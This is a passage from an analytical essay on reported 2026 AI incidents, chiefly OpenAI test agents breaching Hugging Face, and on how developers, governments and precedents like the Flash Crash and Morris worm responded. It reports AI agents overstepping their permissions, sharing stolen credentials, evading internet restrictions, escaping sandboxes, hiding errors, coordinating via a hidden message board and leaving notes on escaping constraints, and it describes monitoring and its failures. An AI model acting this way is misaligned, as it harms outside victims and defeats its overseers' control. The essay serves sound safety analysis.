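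Some people suspected that OpenAI had staged or exaggerated the incident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes a social media user who told its columnist that it was "basically a marketing pitch". The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for days and that law enforcement was involved. The Verge adds that the incident exposed OpenAI to legal trouble and helped a Chinese competitor, because that company's model was used to contain the breach. Hugging Face had also revealed the attack five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. A desire for publicity is therefore a poor explanation of the incident, though it may have influenced how OpenAI described it.

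Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, told The Indian Express that companies describe an AI system as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but as just a tool that a customer misused when the harm is mundane. If she is right, companies will rarely describe everyday damage from competing agents, such as an overloaded server or a misleading advertisement, as misalignment, even when it is.

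People could also make the opposite mistake of reading too much into the incidents. The Indian Express also cites Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge researcher, who argues that words like "scheming" and "rogue" imply an intention that the behaviour may not show. But a developer can investigate why training produced an agent that breaks into other companies without deciding whether the agent intends anything.

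### What OpenAI's staff saw before July

OpenAI's staff were best placed to spot the problem early. An agent left the first note on the message board on 12 May. In late May, a team noticed an agent using the board and others reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue.

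On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server that held the board. The security team blocked one route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. The rebuild erased the board by accident, as the leaders of the response didn't know about the board or hadn't grasped what it meant. The agents set up a new board on the day the company finished rebuilding. Two days later, an agent was using it to share other people's Hugging Face credentials.

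This was a patch in the sense used earlier, because the security team repaired the server it knew was broken but left the agents as willing as before to break the rules. It also counts against the fourth link of the hopeful argument, since experts with full access to the evidence mistook an alignment problem for a security problem. If the agents had belonged to several companies, one company might have seen only the crash and another only the strange messages.

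Platformer also cites a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. Reuters couldn't establish whether the notes were connected to the attack.

A company that runs huge numbers of tests will see plenty of odd behaviour that leads nowhere, so it is easy to judge the staff too harshly in hindsight. OpenAI seems unsure how much blame to accept. It wrote in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its full technical report it wrote "could have".

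OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. Monitoring these tests too might have made the outcome depend less on the staff's judgment. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the attack.

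### Why this event and not an earlier one

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* gives two reasons why the July attack drew attention when similar events hadn't. The attack made a good story, because science fiction seemed to be coming true, and the AI companies, which people regard as authorities, said that it mattered. The table compares the attack with four earlier events that the essay describes.

| Event | Who told the public | Part played by people | Reaction |
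|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state hackers use Claude for most of the work in several attacks (reported November 2025) | Anthropic, prominently | Chose the targets and supervised | Front-page news and one hearing in Congress, then little |
| Attackers use Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican agencies (December 2025 to February 2026) | Mostly small security companies | Chose the targets and directed the attacks | Little coverage, despite hundreds of millions of stolen records |
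| Claude Mythos Preview gets out of its sandbox and posts on public web pages (reported April 2026) | Anthropic, deep inside a 244-page document | None told it to post | Little coverage of the escape |
| JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that automates its attacks from start to finish (reported 1 July 2026) | A security company | Somebody presumably set it up | Coverage in specialist outlets |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July 2026) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Set the test, but didn't direct the attack | Worldwide news and letters from officials |

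Authority can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic itself publicised the Chinese attacks and they made the front pages, yet the urgency was gone within a month. This may be because the attacks did badly on one of MIRI's eight tests, attribution to AI, since people could blame them on the Chinese state. The Mexican attacks also had human culprits. In July, people could blame only the AI or OpenAI.

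Other tests fit less well. The Mexican attacks should have been more visceral than the July attack, which disrupted almost nobody's daily life. The records stolen in Mexico included those of domestic violence victims. The July attack surprised people, but partly because they hadn't heard about the Mythos escape. So an event can meet the test of being unexpected just because earlier warnings didn't reach people.

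The Mythos escape is the hardest case to interpret. It attracted little notice even though no person told the model to publish anything, so the behavior couldn't be blamed on a human attacker. The reason may be that Anthropic mentioned it so quietly, or that it had no outside victim. The July attack had a prominent announcement, an outside victim and no human attacker, and none of the four earlier events had all three. Five events are too few to tell which of these factors mattered most.

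Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a useful comparison because its agents belonged to many different people. It became famous within days, as agents appeared to discuss founding a religion and hiding their conversations from humans. But owners could tell their agents what to post, so readers couldn't distinguish an agent's odd behaviour from its owner's joke. The most concrete fault outsiders found was an exposed database, an ordinary security mistake. Moltbook was unexpected, but it gave people little reason to change how anyone trains AI.

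The earlier events may have had more effect than *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini that US regulators had already had several wake-up moments, including the release of Mythos, which could find weaknesses in software. Officials were therefore already alarmed when the July attack happened. This fits Elmore's view that an event moves people who are prepared for it, but Mythos had prepared them to worry more about cyberattacks than about misalignment.

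The attack didn't convince everyone either. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) quoted Huang as calling the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". Hong reports that in September President Trump called AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

### What the polls can show

Americans were already uneasy about AI, often for reasons unrelated to rogue agents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, 71% worried that AI would permanently destroy too many jobs, and 61% worried about the electricity that data centres use (The Daily Star, *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*). In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. In May, CBS News (2026) found that most younger and older adults expected this too.

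Reuters/Ipsos has also asked people since March 2026 what effect AI is having on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% called it negative in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, the highest share so far and up from 36% in August. But if the August sample was about the same size, the rise would have to be nearly four points to be distinguishable from chance. The August poll was also taken after the attack, so the comparison doesn't show how opinion changed from before it.

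The September poll also came after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction and AI companies called for a slowdown. In the poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed this news. Even a ten-point rise would have had several possible causes.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found a larger change. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. But nearly two years passed between those surveys, and people can be angry about AI for many reasons.

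By autumn, about eight in ten adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people misusing it.

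None of these polls can isolate the effect of the July attack. They also can't show whether people drew a lesson about alignment, because a person who wants AI "under human control" may be thinking of either better-behaved AI or stricter external limits on it.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a better baseline. The center put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so a third round could be compared with opinion just before most people heard the news. Any change would also reflect everything else that has happened since.

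A survey experiment could separate the incident's effect on opinion from that of other news. Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups, which would read about the attack as a case of misalignment, about the same attack as a sandbox failure, or about something unrelated. If the first two groups then supported different measures, that would suggest that people respond to the explanation as well as to the event. With 1,000 people in each group, the experiment could detect differences of about four or five points. But it would measure people's first reactions to a short text, not their beliefs after months of argument about who was to blame.

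## What developers and governments changed after the 2026 incidents

Developers and governments acted without waiting for the public to agree on what had failed. Between July and December 2026, they paused training, rebuilt sandboxes, brought in outside evaluators and signed pledges, but also released more capable models. The last step of the hopeful argument holds only if some of these actions make AI systems better aligned.

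The responses fall into five kinds. The first two are alignment work and containment, which here includes monitoring. The third is disclosure and audit, which let outsiders find out what happened and check a company's claims. The fourth is limits on pace, which delay a training run or a release. The fifth is faster deployment, which puts a powerful model into use sooner, sometimes so that defenders get it before attackers do. Many measures combine several kinds, so the table lists only the main kind for each.

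| Date in 2026 | Measure | Main kind | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI pauses some training of its newest models for two weeks | Pace | The Hugging Face attack, and the hacking ability of its next model, Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces wider monitoring of its strongest models in training and tests | Containment and monitoring | The same two reasons |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the attack | Disclosure and audit | The attack |
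| 26 August | OpenAI describes new training against cheating and unauthorised instructions | Alignment | The attack |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Deployment and defensive use | A product launch, with special access for defenders |
| 9 September | OpenAI endorses four California bills, two of them on auditing AI | Disclosure and audit | A jump in AI capabilities |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models again | Pace | An agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September |
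| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Pace | The model fell short in alignment tests |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Disclosure and audit | Safety and public trust |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside evaluators | Disclosure and audit | The Accord |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Deployment | A product launch |
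| 18 November | OpenAI says it trains its leading models without live internet access | Containment and monitoring | The attack |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Pace | Better safeguards and alignment |
| 30 November | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI propose limits on AI development | Pace | Rapid progress in AI |

### New training and its early results

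In its August account of the attack, OpenAI described training aimed at the faults it had found. More of its graders now score how a model did a task as well as whether it finished. They reward the model for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible. Other training teaches models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them, and to keep to their original permissions even if they find exposed passwords.

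The attack almost certainly shaped this work, since a general scare about hacking would hardly have led anyone to reward a model for giving up. But some of the work had begun before the attack. OpenAI said it had accelerated existing projects, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra's alignment as the result of several long-running projects.

OpenAI also based a test on the attack. It took the hardest tasks from the original hacking exercise and planted tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI reported this six weeks after it admitted responsibility for the attack.

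This is the best evidence that an incident in 2026 led to better alignment, because the model's behaviour changed and not just its surroundings. But OpenAI built the test from the failure it was trying to prevent, so the result doesn't show whether the model learned something more general or only how to avoid that failure. A perfect score also doesn't rule out a low rate of misbehaviour, since a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 such tests in a row.

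Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training had to identify someone from clues in a blog post. The agent wasn't supposed to have live internet access, but it discovered that the system that looks up web addresses could reach the outside world, and it used that system to send questions to a public chatbot.

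OpenAI abandoned that model, although its training was already penalising this behaviour correctly. A model partway through training may not have learned from the penalty yet, but the case is still a reason not to assume that a fault is fixed once developers start penalising it.

Eight days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and stopping it from being lazy when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, which customers pay for, but it had not improved enough at staying within scope, which the July agents had also failed to do.

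Holding back a finished product is costly, so OpenAI's decision to do so is good evidence that alignment tests now affect what it sells. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that release, has a section on deception. But OpenAI sets its own pass mark, so the release alone is weak evidence that it has solved the problem.

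Safety fixes can also cause new problems. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI disclosed another case on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that training models to resist hidden instructions had caused the behaviour. Training agents to distrust one another's instructions is a similar fix, so it will need testing for similar side effects.

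### Stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring

Much of OpenAI's other work assumed that some models would still misbehave. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company separated risky work from the internet and from other internal systems. It also built a monitoring system in which simple detectors watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

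These arrangements only partly worked in the September incident. The training run didn't stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded that the security upgrades made after July had been insufficient. Although OpenAI's sandbox had failed again, the company's response had improved a great deal, since it had taken weeks to understand what its agents were doing before the July attack.

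In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that leading models should train with no live internet access, given the state of alignment research and internet security. To look for new failures before an accident reveals them, OpenAI now has its strongest models try to escape the sandboxes, reach the internet and contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach.

Anthropic also resumed model testing with new security rules and adjusted its training to avoid rogue AI, according to a related headline in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. The isolated computers are meant to make the models harder to steal.

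### Slowing down while still releasing models

OpenAI's two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. The company held back its largest planned run for longer, then restarted it on 28 August. Six days later it launched GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for hacking ability, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself.

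Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model to selected organisations first and that paying customers would follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its most powerful hacking abilities. OpenAI justifies giving defenders access by arguing that other developers, including those who publish open models, will soon catch up. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, cites the idea of a limited "defenders window" for strengthening important systems before attackers have equally good tools.

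That is a reasonable argument for finding and fixing security holes quickly. It is a weaker argument for releasing a general-purpose agent to everyone else, and it doesn't help anyone align one. OpenAI lost time to its delays, but customers still had two new flagship models within four months of the attack.

By mid-September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026) called the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster progress.

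Anthropic acted on its call by moving pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January. Smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

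These delays show that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks, despite what AI companies' employees wrote in their letter about competitive pressure. But according to the Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026), OpenAI said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. This supports the employees' view of longer delays.

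Anthropic and OpenAI now want common rules. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft have also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

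OpenAI's limits would be hard to apply. InfoCom explains that the company wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the scores are difficult to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI also did not specify who would enforce the limits.

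### Few of the promises bind anyone

The main American government measure is the White House Accord. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
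2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". It names no common auditor or test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could pass very different audits. The signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps into law later, in a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

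Voluntary promises can still change what companies do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the Accord when it gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal systems. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

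In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the deal breaks a stronger promise. On 12 September, after a similar pledge from Anthropic, Altman had promised to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from their reports, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. If the evaluators discover that training rewards deception, the audit could directly improve alignment.

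California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 bind companies to transparency and reporting rules for the most advanced AI. But Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, think the July attack probably fell below these laws' threshold for reporting. Even a required report could be little more than a summary. The attack made news around the world, but it might legally have stayed secret if the companies hadn't chosen to disclose it.

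OpenAI now supports a duty to notify an organisation when OpenAI's models bypass its security and access its protected systems or confidential information. In September, OpenAI also introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment, which Kanchwala describes in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. The six cases it disclosed included models hiding errors and misusing credentials. OpenAI had earlier told ITPro that the field had no clear standard for such reports.

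A court could order broader changes. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, so the suit concerns OpenAI's management as well as its sandboxes.

Stronger laws remain proposals. Lehane wrote in September that several serious bills on advanced AI were taking shape in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Amodei has proposed requiring risk assessments before training, independent tests and evaluators inside companies, and letting the government block dangerous models. In a September declaration, the leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail them.

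### How much did the incidents cause?

OpenAI's September pause is the change most clearly linked to an incident. The company stopped work because of a specific failure, said so, and resumed only after it had closed the gap and retested its systems. The new training against cheating and unauthorised instructions is also closely linked to an incident, since it addresses the faults OpenAI found in July.

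The August measures had two causes: the attack and OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI stressed that Astra had taken no part in the attack. OpenAI's existing safety rules would have required stronger protection for such a model even without the attack. The attack better explains why OpenAI began monitoring tests it had previously left unmonitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) mentions both causes for the wider revision of those rules.

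The incidents can't have caused the earlier state laws, because California and New York passed theirs in 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a document on complying with California's law in May, two months before the attack. In September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including some it hadn't supported before. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. Two of these bills have little to do with rogue agents. One protects children who use companion chatbots, and the other requires companies that make DNA to screen orders.

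Anthropic denies that its own incidents caused its delay. It had listed its shares 11 days before the announcement, so it had a reason to present the delay as prudence rather than a response to trouble. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and Anthropic had supported regulation long before that.

The causes of the Accord are harder to separate. Its clause on unintended hacking matches the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed. But there was also a prominent resignation from Anthropic that September, and the companies called for a slowdown. Officials were alarmed about Mythos even earlier, and Kahn and Forlini report that the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA were too.

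By late November, the prospects for safety laws had improved, which The Business Times attributes to Democratic victories in the midterm elections and to public worry about both security and the economy. If a law passes in 2027, worry about jobs may be a bigger cause than the Hugging Face attack.

Competition between companies also produced some of the safety measures, since Altman promised to admit evaluators after Anthropic did. Critch had this helpful kind of competition in mind, but a company that copies a rival's promise can also weaken it.

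### Mostly security, or alignment in the right order?

Only one of the 14 entries in the table is mainly about alignment. OpenAI's November post partly explains why. During research, the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on security and sandboxes. Alignment matters more once a model gets wider access. That order makes sense because a half-trained model is the least likely to behave well, but it also confirms that OpenAI hasn't solved alignment and is containing the risk.

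Security work can also help alignment research. Monitoring caught the September agent, and the monitoring records gave researchers a new failure to study. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies document the risks, including by investigating misalignment, before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Companies would work toward a safety case, the kind of structured argument engineers use to justify running a nuclear plant or an aircraft. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make an equally rigorous one for AI.

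Counting announcements is a poor way to measure effort, and the direct measures mostly lump alignment together with other work:

- **Computing power:** OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. If it watched half of that work, the overall increase would be 10%. None of this is alignment training.
- **Staff:** OpenAI moved people to security, safety and alignment without saying how many. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities, and is moving more than 100 other employees, but their new teams also cover compliance and monitoring.
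- **Published results:** OpenAI's planted-target test and the independent study of the July agents both deal directly with alignment. Apollo's two reports should add to them.

The share of a company's computing power that goes to alignment research would be more informative, especially if the company published it every year.

Researchers could also check whether the incidents become rarer. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. That period ended before most of these measures began, so its count could serve as a baseline. But the count will also rise if people use more agents or report more of what goes wrong. If agents did twice as much work and caused 20% more incidents, the number of incidents per task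 would fall by 40%.

Some critics think the whole response is too weak. OpenAI had already paused training twice and held back a model by November, when Hindustan Times complained that AI companies routinely call for a slowdown but never seem to follow through. Anthropic announced its delay soon afterwards. A more accurate criticism is that each delay lasted weeks and ended when the company decided it should.

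Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Casar said blog posts are nice but laws are better. Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He believes people can build AI safely if they go slowly enough, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

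Others think the response is already excessive. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that warnings about the technology were becoming a panic. He also called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning the rules would mainly protect the companies that helped write them. Terry (2026) found in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks has a point about incentives, since established companies can afford audits more easily than new ones. That is a reason to limit the rules to the largest developers, as OpenAI proposes, but it doesn't show that the faults in their models are harmless.

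### Agents that belong to different owners

Almost every measure concerns a company's control of its own AI. The Accord makes each company responsible for its own technology, and banks that restrict AI agents restrict only the ones they run. If trading agents from 20 companies together caused a crash, every company might still have passed its audit.

OpenAI's work on agents that trust one another too readily comes closest to an exception. It arose from OpenAI's own agents, but a model that learns to question instructions from unfamiliar sources should also be harder for another company's agent to manipulate. The training wouldn't help with a social dilemma like the overloaded freight server, where no agent deceives another.

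IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen unexpected collaboration between agents in its own tests. IST asked developers to disclose how agents worked together in other incidents too. That would help investigators identify dangerous combinations that separate reports on each model could miss.

Covino and colleagues propose two measures that would apply across companies. Every agent that deals with critical infrastructure, such as power or water, would have a lasting, verifiable identifier. The main AI and cloud companies would also work together through an exchange to detect and disrupt agents that attack computer systems.

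Identifiers could help prevent overload as well as catch attackers. The freight server's owner could end the overload by charging for constant use, but only if it knew whom to bill. An agent that could pose as a hundred customers would escape both the charge and any limit on each customer. Identifiers would make either remedy workable without changing any agent's goals, so they would make competition between agents less harmful even if alignment research made no progress.

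## What earlier failures led to, and what that says about preparing

It is too early to know whether the measures of 2026 will last, but we have long records of what followed older failures in connected systems. On 6 May 2010, trading programs owned by many firms drove US share prices down and back up in about half an hour. In November 1988, a program that copied itself clogged thousands of computers on the early internet. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved only one nuclear plant, but it led separate companies to inspect one another, as AI developers may have to do.

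| Failure | Harm | First lasting response | What the response addressed | Did it reach the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A wrecked reactor, no proven deaths | An industry body that inspects plants, after nine months | Training and the sharing of lessons | Largely |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Lost work worth between $100,000 and $10 million | An emergency response team, after 12 days | Communication during an attack | No, insecure software remained common |
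| Flash Crash, 2010 | Losses for people who sold at the bottom | Trading pauses for single shares, after about five weeks | Sudden price swings | No, trading programs still react to one another |

### The Flash Crash

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Two US financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together and reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

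This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some of the contracts and then sold them, largely to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a 9% rule raises sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even with no new buyers. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

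The futures exchange's computers then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had stopped trading because prices were moving strangely, and some orders to sell met only "stub quotes", placeholder offers as low as one cent that nobody expected to honour. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

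Most of the programs did roughly what their owners had designed them to do, which makes the crash a close precedent for harm from competing AI agents. People still disagree about its cause. Goehmann (2025), in *AI and the stock market*, agrees that similar algorithms triggered one another, but blames small data errors for starting the crash. The regulators' staff investigated delays in price data and didn't consider them the main cause. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

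The regulators' full report took almost five months, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that the report recommended no specific policies. The SEC's bulletin *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains that the agency had already approved five-minute trading pauses in June 2010 for any large company's shares whose price moved sharply within five minutes. Later that year it approved a ban on stub quotes, the direct cause of the one-cent trades.

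In April 2013 a system called "limit up-limit down" began to replace the pauses. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

A better record of who had ordered what took much longer. The SEC proposed a "consolidated audit trail" 20 days after the crash. *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), on the SEC's website, shows that the agency adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was fully working only in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) puts the original 2025 budget at over $248 million, compared with a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year.

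The audit trail covers shares and options but not futures, the market where the crash began. The SEC is now reviewing the whole system. In March 2026 it approved cost-saving measures that include deleting data more than three years old, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). Prosecutors took almost five years to charge Sarao, so data could be deleted before investigators know what to look for.

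### How the trading halts performed in 2015

A worldwide sell-off severely tested the halts on 24 August 2015, when it reached New York at the opening bell. Trading halted 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that 1,058 of these halts affected exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares but hold many investments. Nearly half of the securities these funds held hadn't opened on the New York Stock Exchange, which made it hard to tell what the funds were worth. One financial adviser's clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes.

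Even funds that held the same shares behaved differently. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compared three funds that track the S&P 500. Two stayed fairly close to the futures price. Trading in the third halted twice, and after the first halt the gap between its buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times the average before trading halted again. Trading in another fund in the study halted 11 times.

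The halts also slowed the recovery. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* explains that the rules restricted how quickly a fund could rebound after a sharp fall. One exchange, NYSE Arca, also limited the prices at which a halted fund could reopen, which left many orders unfilled.

The market-wide trading halt never took effect, because it required a 7% fall in the S&P 500 and the official index fell only 5.2%. The largest fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC staff's findings, the likely reason for the difference is that many shares hadn't yet opened on their main exchange, and the index was still using their closing prices from the previous Friday.

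The exchanges corrected some of these faults in November 2017. Trading in a halted share now resumes only after its main exchange holds an auction, and the range of allowed prices widens gradually if the auction needs more time. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the system permanent. It cites a study in which SEC economists found, under some methods, that the price bands reduced brief extreme swings more than the original pauses had.

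The halts therefore improved, but only after a second bad day exposed their weaknesses. They are also a form of containment, since they give people time to think but don't change how trading programs respond to one another.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, people at several American research centres noticed a program copying itself from computer to computer. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had released it. The worm exploited flaws in two common programs, guessed passwords, and used a feature that let users of some computers access others without a password, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

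Morris hadn't meant to shut the computers down. When the worm reached a computer that already had a copy, one of the two usually stopped. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by faking a copy, so Morris made one in seven copies keep running anyway. He badly underestimated how often copies would arrive. A computer that received 70 of them would have about ten running at once, enough to slow it to a crawl.

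Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The press reported 6,000, about a tenth of the internet. GAO traced this figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that it could have with a few changes.

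The internet already consisted of more than 500 networks, with no one in charge of them all. University researchers published repairs for both flaws within two days, but many sites had disconnected for safety, which made it harder for the repairs to reach them. People who found the worm didn't know whom to tell. An accident involving AI agents from many companies could cause the same confusion.

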